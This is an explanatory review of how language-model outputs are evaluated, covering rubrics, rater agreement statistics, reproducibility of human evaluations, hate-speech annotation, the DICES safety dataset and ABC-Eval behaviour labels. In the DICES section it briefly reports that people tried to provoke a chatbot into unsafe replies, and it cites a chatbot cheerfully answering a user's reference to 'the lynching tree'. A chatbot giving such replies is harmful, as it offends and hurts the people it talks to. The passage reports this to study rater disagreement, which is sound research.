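# Rule-based labelling in place of subjective human evaluation of language models: cost, consistency and nuance

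## What subjective and rule-based evaluation are

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a benchmark is a standard test for comparing such models. A benchmark consists of a set of prompts (the questions or instructions that every model receives), the models' outputs, a label for each output, and an aggregate score, usually an average of the labels. Multiple-choice answers are easy to label because a program can compare them with an answer key. Essays, summaries and medical advice have no such key, so a person or a program has to read each one and decide which label it deserves.

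In subjective evaluation, the traditional method, a person gives an overall verdict on a language model's output. A rule-based label instead comes from applying a criterion fixed in advance. People who turn to rules usually hope for labels that cost less and stay the same when the evaluation is repeated. They risk losing nuance, since a text can be good or bad in ways that nobody thought to include in the rules.

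### Overall judgements

Subjective evaluation takes two main forms. In an overall rating, a person reads one output and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters who give numbers have to decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4, and they decide differently. Comparisons avoid that problem, but they show only which output is better, not how good either one is. Evaluators turn the choices into a score by counting them, for instance by calculating the share of comparisons each model wins.

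Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, counted the kinds of human judgement used in 284 recent papers on generating longer texts. Pairwise comparisons appeared in 22% of the papers, agree-or-disagree scales in 22%, numeric scales in 21% and yes-or-no judgements in 26%, with some papers using several. The yes-or-no judgements could be subjective, as in "Is this a good answer?", or rule-based, as in "Does this answer state the dose?", which gives the rater a condition to check.

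A rater's overall impression may combine more than one judgement. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) distinguish quality from preference, since a reader may think a story is good but dislike that kind of story. They also distinguish the experience of the person who used a system from the judgement of someone who only reads the result. A rater who has to give a single score must combine preference with quality, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

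### Four kinds of rule

Program checks are the strictest kind of rule. A deterministic program decides whether an output meets a criterion, such as staying within a word limit or including a required phrase. The benchmark IFEval uses these checks.

With detailed guidelines, people still read the outputs, but they follow written definitions, examples and rulings on borderline cases. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, use an example from image labelling to show how much the guidelines have to cover. The question "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves unclear how a rater should label a toy dog, a dog half out of the frame, or a wolf.

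A behaviour label records whether a particular behaviour occurred at a particular point in a conversation, for example, whether a turn contradicts an earlier one or ignores the user's question. The score is a rate, such as contradictions per hundred turns.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points. HealthBench is a large example, for which physicians wrote criteria about medical conversations. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, gives the usual arithmetic. An output earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for listed faults, and the program divides the total by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for stating the dose, and takes off 4 for false reassurance. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5. The arithmetic is exact, but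 a person chose the point values, so some of the judgement that a rater would have made about each answer is instead made when writing the rubric.

Teachers also use what Rao and Callison-Burch call holistic rubrics, which give one score for the whole piece of work. These belong with overall ratings, despite being called rubrics. Only analytic rubrics, which require a separate decision on each criterion, produce rule-based labels.

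### The form of the judgement and who applies it

An evaluator chooses whether to judge overall or by criterion, and separately chooses whether a person, a program or a language model makes the judgement. Every combination is possible, but discussions of evaluation often treat the two choices as one by contrasting "human judgement" with "automatic grading".

| Who applies it | One overall judgement | Separate criteria |
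|---|---|---|
| A person | An expert rates an answer 4 out of 5 | An expert marks which required facts an answer contains |
| A program | A program scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary | A checker counts the words and compares the count with a limit |
| A language model | A language-model judge picks the better of two answers | A language-model judge decides on each line of a rubric in turn |

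A team that replaces people's ratings with those of a language model following a rubric changes both the judge and the criteria, so either or both could explain a change in scores. The lower left cell, where a language model picks the best response without explicit criteria, fits neither subjective human evaluation nor rule-based labelling.

Judges can apply the same written rule and still reach different answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge reports from three research systems against the same 931 yes-or-no criteria, which AI researchers had written for 65 research questions. The two judges gave the same label 78.5% of the time. OpenAI's system earned 62% of the available points from one judge and 77% from the other, though both judges ranked the three systems in the same order.

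### Why subjective evaluations are hard to repeat

Some of the inconsistency in subjective evaluation comes from the raters. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they saw the same item again a short time later. Ratings are least stable near the middle of a scale, where most competent but unremarkable outputs belong. Small panels add to the problem because one unusual rater can shift the average. Mei and colleagues found that papers reporting the number of raters most often used three.

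Human evaluations are also poorly reported. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that readers need to judge or repeat one, such as the raters' instructions and pay. The median paper reported 7. Only about half gave the raters' guidelines, and none of the research teams had calculated in advance how many outputs they needed to label.

Under 5% of human evaluations in language research are repeatable, according to a widely quoted figure from ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories re-run published human evaluations. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) count an evaluation as repeatable if enough details are public, and there is no prohibitive barrier, for another team to run it again with the same design. Whether the second run gives the same result is a separate property, which they call reproducibility. Elangovan and colleagues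 quote the figure beside a remark about the replication crisis in science, so a reader could easily misread it as meaning that 95% of results had failed on a second try.

A companion paper by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, explains how the team arrived at the figure. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 by keyword search and kept 116, excluding those that had no suitable human evaluation, would cost more than $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the 116 included enough information for a repeat. The team then wrote to the authors, received replies for 39% of the papers and ended up with enough information to go forward with 20. In a random sample of 20 other papers, the share with enough published information was again 5%, or one paper. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain,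 but it is hard to doubt that few papers publish enough for a repeat.

Only one of the six experiments that the project first chose to repeat seemed free of flaws. Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that every experiment they had selected had flaws, including cases where the original researchers had shown raters the wrong outputs.

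Among the repeated evaluations that Belz and colleagues had collected by 2023, none preserved the original order of the systems on every criterion. More recent results are mixed. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the original and repeated scores spread around their mean, as a percentage. It rates a spread of up to about 10% as good and above about 30% as poor. Across the studies from 2023 to 2025, the spread averaged 16% for comparisons and rankings and 23% for direct ratings. In one study, raters chose which of two generated texts was closer in meaning to the input. Two laboratories repeated it with 120 raters each, and both got the same order of systems as the original. In another, raters scored the readability of questions and answers for children's stories from 1 to 5. Every system's average fell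 by more than half a point in the repeat, but the order of the systems stayed the same.

Even explicit questions can produce unstable labels, as two other cases in the same report show. In the first, pairs of raters answered a simple yes-or-no question, whether a definition of a scientific term contained an error, and they could look things up. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the best system became the worst. In the second case, raters counted redundancies in a text. This was the least reproducible task in the report, with a spread of about 150. Both tasks had only two raters, which may explain part of the instability.

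### Agreement and chance

The usual check on labels is cheaper than a full repeat: two raters label the same outputs, and somebody counts how often they match. The result is percentage agreement. It can flatter the raters badly, because two people who label at random will match some of the time, and will match very often if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

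kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the raters would match if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as in their actual ratings. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers for harmful advice. Both mark the same 89 answers as harmless and the same 1 as harmful, and each marks 5 others as harmful that the other rater marks as harmless. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Each rater has labelled 6% of the answers harmful and 94% harmless, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The low value reflects a real weakness, since the raters agreed on only 1 of the 11 answers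 that either of them marked as harmful. If they had agreed that 45 answers were harmful and 45 were harmless, with the same 10 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

This happens with real data too. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on their left eyes. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers altered the data to make both verdicts about equally common, while keeping 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas between studies whose labels differ in frequency, and regard the cut-offs for words like "slight" and "good" as somewhat arbitrary. They recommend reporting agreement on each label separately. In the chatbot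 example, agreement is 95% for "harmless" and 17% for "harmful", which is far more useful than either summary figure.

Low agreement on single items does not always make the final ranking unreliable. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an evaluation in which three people ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and ordered labels), was only 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat. But the three sources of explanations came out in the same order both times when averaged over all the items.

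### Repeatable and wrong

All these measures concern whether labels come out the same. They don't establish validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a benchmark of medical advice might have the criterion "tells the user to seek medical help" and a checker that searches each output for the word "doctor". The checker would pass "There is no need to see a doctor" and fail "Go to the emergency department now". Both labels are wrong, even though the checker would give the same ones on every run.

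People can also be consistently wrong. Elangovan and colleagues review psychological evidence that readers tend to believe statements that are easy to process. If fluent prose misleads a whole panel in the same way, its ratings will show high agreement but low validity. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found 9 that used impression-based scales to assess whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete. For such qualities, they recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one, which replaces an impression with rules to improve validity rather than to reduce cost.

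Validity is also harder to test than agreement, because the test needs a better standard to compare with. Researchers commonly validate a checker or a language-model judge by comparing its labels with human ones. Belz and colleagues pointed out in *Missing Information* that if the reliability of human evaluations is unknown, so is the reliability of the automatic methods tested against them. A rule may therefore match a panel of raters poorly because the panel's ratings are unreliable.

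### Three kinds of nuance

The standard complaint against rules is that they lose nuance. The word covers three different losses, which call for different remedies.

Rule-based evaluation can miss qualities that no criterion covers. A reply to a bereaved person can be accurate, complete and the right length but still cold. Lee and colleagues measured things that benchmarks seldom include, such as whether people enjoyed working with a model, and found that models with better outputs on conventional measures did not always serve their users better. An evaluator who notices such a gap can add a criterion, but gaps are hard to notice because nothing in a rubric shows what its writers forgot.

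Rules can also erase differences of degree. Under a pass-or-fail criterion, an answer that barely passes gets the same label as an excellent one. Ordered levels preserve some of the difference but can reduce agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch had a language-model judge label 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label on 87% of them for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but on only 38% to 58% for four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On the graded criteria, it was within one step of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. Because the test included only one yes-or-no criterion, the gap may be due as much to the subject of that criterion as to its form.

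Overall ratings also lose information. The rater may well have noticed that the reply was cold, but a score of 3 out of 5 does not record that, and a pairwise choice does not record how much better one answer was.

The remaining loss is reasonable disagreement. Two careful readers can differ over whether advice is too blunt without either being mistaken, and a single label per output, or a majority vote, hides that difference. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) goes further and leaves open whether a text has an objective quality at all. But Mei and colleagues note that agreement statistics can mix real differences of opinion with confusion over unclear instructions. More precise instructions will raise kappa in both cases, but this is an improvement only where the raters were confused, because a rule that settles a real difference of opinion just imposes one of the views.

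## Detailed guidelines for human raters: the hate-speech experiment

Hate speech is a good subject for studying how written guidelines affect differences of opinion, because people sincerely disagree about what counts as hate speech and companies still have to decide which posts to remove. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who commissions labels should first decide how to handle such disagreement. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and every rater applies it, whether or not they share it.

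### What each approach offers

Descriptive labels show how opinion is distributed and which items people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer can also compare a model's label with the raters' labels to estimate how many users would accept the model's.

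This is expensive, because a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from a defined population. One of the datasets they mention had 641 raters but only 15 posts. Agreement statistics also no longer measure the quality of the labels, because raters are free to differ and there is no correct label to check theirs against.

In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the team can correct either. The guidelines also put the chosen view in writing, so other people can challenge it. But they are hard to write, because someone has to choose whose view to encode and the writers need to know both the subject and the data. The writers also can't foresee every case, so raters use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps. Raters need time to learn the guidelines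 too, and the ones for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

Many datasets fall between the two approaches. Their creators give raters a brief definition containing words like "problematic", then take a majority vote. Röttger and colleagues consider this the worst choice, because the labels neither record the range of raters' beliefs nor consistently reflect one belief.

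### The experiment

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers had picked posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

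| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Full written guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

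Agreement of 73.9% was only modestly higher than the 67% or so that chance alone would have produced, judging by the kappa. The group with detailed guidelines reached 93.7% agreement, far above the roughly 71% expected by chance.

The second group differed from the first in two ways, because it had detailed guidelines and the researchers had also told its members to put their personal feelings aside. With only these two groups, the instruction to be objective might have explained the gain in agreement. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with a definition that counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. These raters agreed with each other no more than the people who gave personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The raters probably used their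 own idea of what "abusive" means. Naming a criterion without explaining it did not make the ratings more consistent, so a rubric line such as "the answer is empathetic" may have the same problem if it isn't explained.

The posts were unusually contentious, so the figures are weak evidence of how much raters would agree on ordinary ones. The experiment also tested nothing between a one-sentence definition and full guidelines, so it does not show how much detail was necessary.

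Detailed guidelines don't always work this well. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters deciding whether a text contained stigma agreed on 66% of items across several rounds, even though the team discussed disagreements and revised its guidelines. One new rater's agreement with two experienced raters was barely above chance, with chance-corrected scores of 0.08 and 0.11. Training raters to apply guidelines adds to the cost of using them, and a team has to repeat the training whenever it replaces a rater.

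### What high agreement leaves open

Röttger and colleagues assigned raters at random, so the guidelines very probably caused the rise in agreement. Most labelling projects have no comparison group, so a high kappa is weaker evidence that raters followed the rules. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of raters assess 200 sentences using 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled each sentence directly. The other pair recorded only which guidelines applied, and the researchers converted those records into labels.

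Agreement on the final labels was similar in both pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 and 0.62 in the two batches for the first pair and 0.46 and 0.58 for the second. The second pair agreed less on which guidelines applied (0.29 and 0.39), so they often gave a sentence the same label for different reasons. The raters in the first pair reported relying more on their own criteria and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Recording the guidelines made such differences visible, but a batch of 100 sentences took about 150 minutes instead of 60. All these numbers are rough because each pair had only two raters.

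Even if raters applied a rule perfectly, that would not show it was the right rule. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen et al., 2022) lists choices that anyone defining hate speech has to make, including which groups to protect, whether attacks on a socially dominant group count, and whether it matters who is speaking. Belgian law, for example, treats language as a basis for a protected group, and Dutch law does not. If one panel of raters followed guidelines based on Belgian law and another followed guidelines based on Dutch law, they could give opposite labels to a post attacking people for the language they speak, even if raters within each panel agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1).

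Breaking a verdict into factual criteria can also change the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same item differently when asked whether it has certain features than when asked whether it violates a rule about those features. A rubric that computes violations from factual answers may therefore flag an output that the same raters would have excused, or pass one they would have flagged.

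### Chatbot safety and the DICES dataset

The same problem arises when people label a language model's outputs. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One set has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the United States and India. A second has 350 conversations, all rated by the same American panel. They recruited 123 people for this panel, aiming for balance across age and ethnic groups, and removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

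Each rater on the American panel answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it contained misinformation or incited hatred. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict on the conversation "unsafe". The criteria and the rule for combining answers were explicit, but raters still had to decide what counted as incitement, for example. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated alphas of around 0.2 for the panel, which indicates poor agreement, although they suspect that the statistic overcorrects for the larger number of safe ratings.

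A safety expert had also labelled all 350 conversations, and the panel's majority disagreed with the expert on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The expert came from the team that writes rating guidelines, so some of the disagreement may reflect a difference between company policy and public opinion rather than a mistake by either side.

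Majority votes also depend on who is voting. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Only 36% of the White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black raters. If a benchmark had used three raters drawn at random from the panel's White members, the chance of at least two calling it unsafe would have been about 29%. With three of the Black members, it would have been about 79%. Either way, the published dataset would contain a single label that did not show the difference between the groups. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements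 by simple majority and 78, more than half, that do not report who the raters were.

Across the whole set, differences between groups are less simple than in this example. Prabhakaran and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 indicates a shared perspective. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Latine raters scored 1.14, White men 1.26 and Asian women 0.54, so Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another. White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole panel.

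Homan and colleagues instead used a statistical model of both sets to examine which groups were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, holding other characteristics constant. Ethnicity had little clear effect alone, but it did have one in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. They also report a strong effect of age, but their text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it.

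In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalyse DICES and two other datasets, looking for conversations where opinion has two separate peaks, which an average or an agreement score can hide. They find that both gender and ethnicity help to explain such splits. If men and women split in opposite directions on two items, pooling the labels can cancel out the differences, which may be one reason other methods miss an effect of gender. They also estimate that 20 raters per item are enough for this kind of analysis. That would take far less rater time than DICES, whose 104 raters needed roughly 1,200 hours for 350 conversations at the panel's median time of two minutes per conversation.

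Demographic groups are only a stand-in for people's knowledge and experience. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) points out that the categories are coarse, and that recording someone's ethnicity does not ensure that they draw on the relevant experience while reading. Group differences also do not identify every sincere disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate disagreements caused by different beliefs from those caused by mistakes or badly designed questions.

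### Scoring models against the spread of labels

A benchmark can keep raters' disagreement in its answer key if that disagreement carries information. The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition for research teams, does this for models that classify text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, four raters used a scale from −5 to 5 to judge how far two questions were paraphrases: "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average of 1.25 doesn't reflect any rater's opinion.

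Teams could enter two tasks. In the first, a model predicts the share of raters who will choose each label, and its score is the distance between the predicted and actual shares. For yes-or-no labels, the organisers add up the gaps between the two shares for each label. If half the raters call a reply ironic and the model predicts 70%, the gap is 0.2 for "ironic" and 0.2 for "not ironic", a distance of 0.4. On ordered scales, they also count how many points the prediction is off by. If four raters score a reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 for sarcasm, a model that wrongly predicts they will all choose 1 is off by an average of 0.75 points, and one that wrongly predicts they will all choose 6 is off by 4.25.

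The second task is to predict each rater's labels. The best system mislabelled 28.9% of the irony judgements, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that gave the most common label, and no other team beat the baseline by a significant margin. It did better at predicting the share of raters who chose each label, with an average distance of 0.42 on irony against 0.52 for the baseline. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped, which supports the complaint that demographics are a poor stand-in for a rater's views. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether models can predict the views of new people.

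Judging such predictions takes more than one measure. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures both whether a model identifies which items people disagree about and whether it predicts the proportion of people who choose each label. If 20% of raters find a post offensive and a model predicts 80%, the predicted amount of disagreement is right but the predicted majority view is wrong. According to a review of related work in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the spread of labels from language models matches human disagreement only partly, and the match varies between models.

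Discarding disagreement also affects the choice of a language-model judge. Teams usually pick the judge that best matches a single human label per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable still has to choose one, and that people and models may resolve such cases differently. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

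### When there has to be one standard

A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and it should treat similar posts alike, so it needs a prescriptive standard rather than a distribution of opinions. Khurana and colleagues make this case for most hate-speech detection, and add that the standard should fit its use. A platform may want a broad definition to keep its users comfortable, while a tool for law enforcement needs a narrow one. They accept that borderline cases will remain, since even courts interpret hate-speech law inconsistently, but a clear definition can limit disagreement to them. Röttger and colleagues agree that a developer may need one specified behaviour, even on a subject where several would be defensible.

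A leaderboard also has to put models in a single order, but it can do so without giving each output a single label. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) note in *STABLEVAL* that when one vote decides an item's label, removing one rater can change that label, and enough changes can reorder the models. Their method estimates how strict and how reliable each rater is, then gives partial credit. If the ratings imply a 70% chance that an answer is correct, a 20% chance that it is half right and a 10% chance that it is wrong, the answer earns 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 points. In their tests, this produced steadier rankings than majority voting.

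But the method assumes that every output has one true level of quality, which raters perceive more or less accurately. That is plausible when they judge whether a summary matches its source. For the conversation about the lynching tree, the method would treat the difference between Black and White raters as strictness or error, because it cannot represent two groups who disagree and are both right. A benchmark that keeps its individual labels can at least publish a separate ranking from each group's ratings, so readers can check whether the order of the models depends on whose standard the benchmark chose.

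## Behaviour labels for chatbot conversations: ABC-Eval

The posts in the hate-speech experiment were short enough for one label each, but a chatbot conversation may contain fifteen replies, some good and some bad. A single rating of 3 out of 5 for the whole conversation doesn't show which were which. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) proposed ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), a method that instead gives every reply a set of yes-or-no behaviour labels.

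### The labels and the training

Finch and colleagues compiled 16 candidate labels from earlier research on chatbot errors and good conversation, and divided them into eight tasks.

| Task | Labels for a reply |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable |
| Offensiveness | Antisocial |
| Personal information | States the chatbot's preferences; describes its life |
| Emotion | Empathetic; lacks empathy |
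| Common sense | Contradicts common knowledge |
| Facts | Uses a fact correctly; gets a fact wrong |
| Consistency | Contradicts the chatbot's earlier replies; contradicts or misremembers the user; repeats information needlessly |
| Relevance | Ignores the user; adds irrelevant information; follows up on the last message; changes the topic |

ABC-Eval uses small labelling tasks because raters in an early pilot, who handled four to nine labels at a time, agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18). With one to four labels per task, alpha among graduate-level raters rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations had changed too.

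Each label came with a definition and examples. The guidelines for "antisocial", for instance, exclude calling someone crazy for thinking pizza is the best food, because the reply mainly expresses an opinion. In doubtful cases, raters had to decide whether most people would find the reply shockingly inappropriate, so the rule still relied on their judgement.

The annotation was prescriptive because raters were trained and tested against the researchers' labels before starting a task. They labelled three practice conversations that the researchers had rewritten to include clear and borderline examples. After each one, they saw where their labels differed from the researchers' and why. The third conversation was also a test, which raters passed if they made mistakes on no more than one reply for the clarity and offensiveness tasks, or two for the others.

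Too few students took part as raters, and few Mechanical Turk workers passed the tests, so the team eventually used experienced workers from the labelling company Surge HQ. They earned about $20 an hour, twice what the team had offered the other groups.

### From labels to a score

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog has died. The chatbot responds sympathetically and asks what the dog was like, so a rater marks the reply as empathetic and as a follow-up. The woman describes a lazy greyhound and asks whether the chatbot has pets. It mentions having two cats, which counts as information about its life. When she says a cat might suit her, the chatbot asks whether she has ever had a pet, which is a needless repetition. She points this out, but the chatbot says it has never owned an animal and asks about her favourite film. The rater marks this reply as a self-contradiction, as ignoring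 the user, as irrelevant and as a change of topic. The woman names a film, and the chatbot asks which scene she liked best, which is another follow-up.

The self-contradiction rate for this conversation is 1 in 5, or 20%, and the follow-up rate is 40%. ABC-Eval does not combine the rates into one number. It scores a chatbot by pooling the replies from all of the chatbot's conversations. If a second conversation has 15 replies and one self-contradiction, the chatbot's self-contradiction rate is (1 + 1) / (5 + 15), or 10%.

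These rates would help a developer find the fault, but they don't show how serious it is. Asking a grieving pet owner whether she has ever had a pet counts as one repetition, the same as asking twice about the weather. The rater could also mark the reply as lacking empathy, but could not record how severe the lapse was. None of the 16 labels records whether the conversation was interesting.

### How the labels compared with ratings

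In the main study, 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots: Blender2, Emora, BART-FiD-RAG and a version of Blender designed to avoid contradictions. The conversations averaged 30 turns, about half of them from the chatbot. The students rated the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5 and, after every two conversations, chose the better one.

Outside raters then evaluated the conversations in four ways: they assigned behaviour labels, rated each reply, rated each whole conversation, and compared conversations in pairs. The ratings and comparisons covered the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance, engagingness and overall quality. A second rater also evaluated 100 of the conversations.

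Raters agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. But the paper describes rater training only for the behaviour labels, which may explain some of the higher agreement. When raters judged overall quality, they agreed more on comparisons than on whole-conversation ratings.

The yes-or-no format may itself help. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They chose a yes-or-no label because they expected comparisons to add noise, although judging a reply "reasonable" still relies on a general impression.

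To test validity, Finch and colleagues checked how well the outside raters' labels and scores predicted the students' own judgements of quality. Emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense mattered most, while displays of knowledge mattered little. On the qualities that mattered, behaviour labels generally predicted the students' judgements better than the corresponding ratings did, and comparisons did worst. The full set of behaviour labels also explained more of the variation in quality than any other method's full set. But this test excluded the outside raters' scores for overall quality, so it does not show that 16 labels predict a user's opinion better than asking another person how good the conversation was.

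Sensitivity is a measure's ability to detect differences between chatbots. The four chatbots form six pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each measure distinguished at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

| Quality | Behaviour labels | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
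| Information | Wrong fact 6, correct fact 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotion | Lacks empathy 5, empathetic 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant 2, ignores user 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | No label | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Behaviour labels did well on contradictions and facts, but ratings of each reply did slightly better on relevance. Across all measures, behaviour labels and ratings of each reply both distinguished an average of 3.3 pairs of chatbots, compared with 2.3 for whole-conversation ratings and 0.8 for comparisons. Much of the gain in sensitivity may therefore have come from judging replies separately, whether by rule or by impression. Sensitivity also doesn't prove validity, since the number of words per reply might distinguish every pair.

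The researchers also tested whether each measure added information that the others lacked. Most of the behaviour labels related to quality did, and so did ratings of individual replies. Ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more, perhaps because a rater's general impression influenced all eight scores.

The chatbots were from 2021 or earlier, so their results are now out of date. Between 15% and 20% of their replies contradicted common sense, which is two or three in a typical conversation, and about 10% ignored the user.

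### Rules that cost more than opinions

The median time to evaluate a conversation was 2.8 minutes for one set of whole-conversation ratings, 4.4 for comparisons, 15.2 for behaviour labels and 19.9 for ratings of each reply. The 15.2 minutes covers the smaller set of labels the team recommended after the study; all 16 labels took 25.6 minutes. The time for comparisons seems to cover two conversations, because the payments match about 200 comparisons.

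Even the reduced set of labels took more than five times as long as rating the whole conversation. With 16 labels and about 15 replies, a full evaluation requires about 240 decisions, compared with eight for whole-conversation ratings. Each labelling decision took about 6 seconds, compared with 10 for rating a reply from 1 to 5. The team estimated that, at $20 an hour, evaluating all 400 conversations would cost $374 with whole-conversation ratings and $2,023 with the reduced set. Writing the practice conversations and training the raters would add to the second figure. Explicit rules can therefore cost more than overall ratings when people apply them.

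Finch and colleagues recommend using whole-conversation ratings to measure general quality, which they consider probably the most cost-effective and robust method, and adding behaviour labels to diagnose particular strengths and weaknesses. The ratings may also reveal a problem that no label covers. Developers can choose only the labels that matter to them. At the rates the team paid, whole-conversation ratings plus the consistency task would cost $1.47 per conversation, while all eight labelling tasks would cost $8.54.

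### Language models as labellers

One way to reduce the cost is to have a language model assign the labels. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 label nine of the behaviours. This cost about $0.02 per behaviour per conversation, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for people. The guidelines written for people worked badly as prompts, so the researchers rewrote them. Including the original examples made the results worse. The people and the model therefore followed slightly different rules.

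They tested the model on 1,634 replies that two people had already labelled. The two people gave the same answer on self-contradiction for 93% of replies and ChatGPT matched them on 83%, but self-contradictions were so rare that a program that never reported one would have scored about 94%. The F1 score avoids this problem by considering only the replies that someone marked:

F1 = 2 × (replies both marked) / (replies the first marked + replies the second marked)

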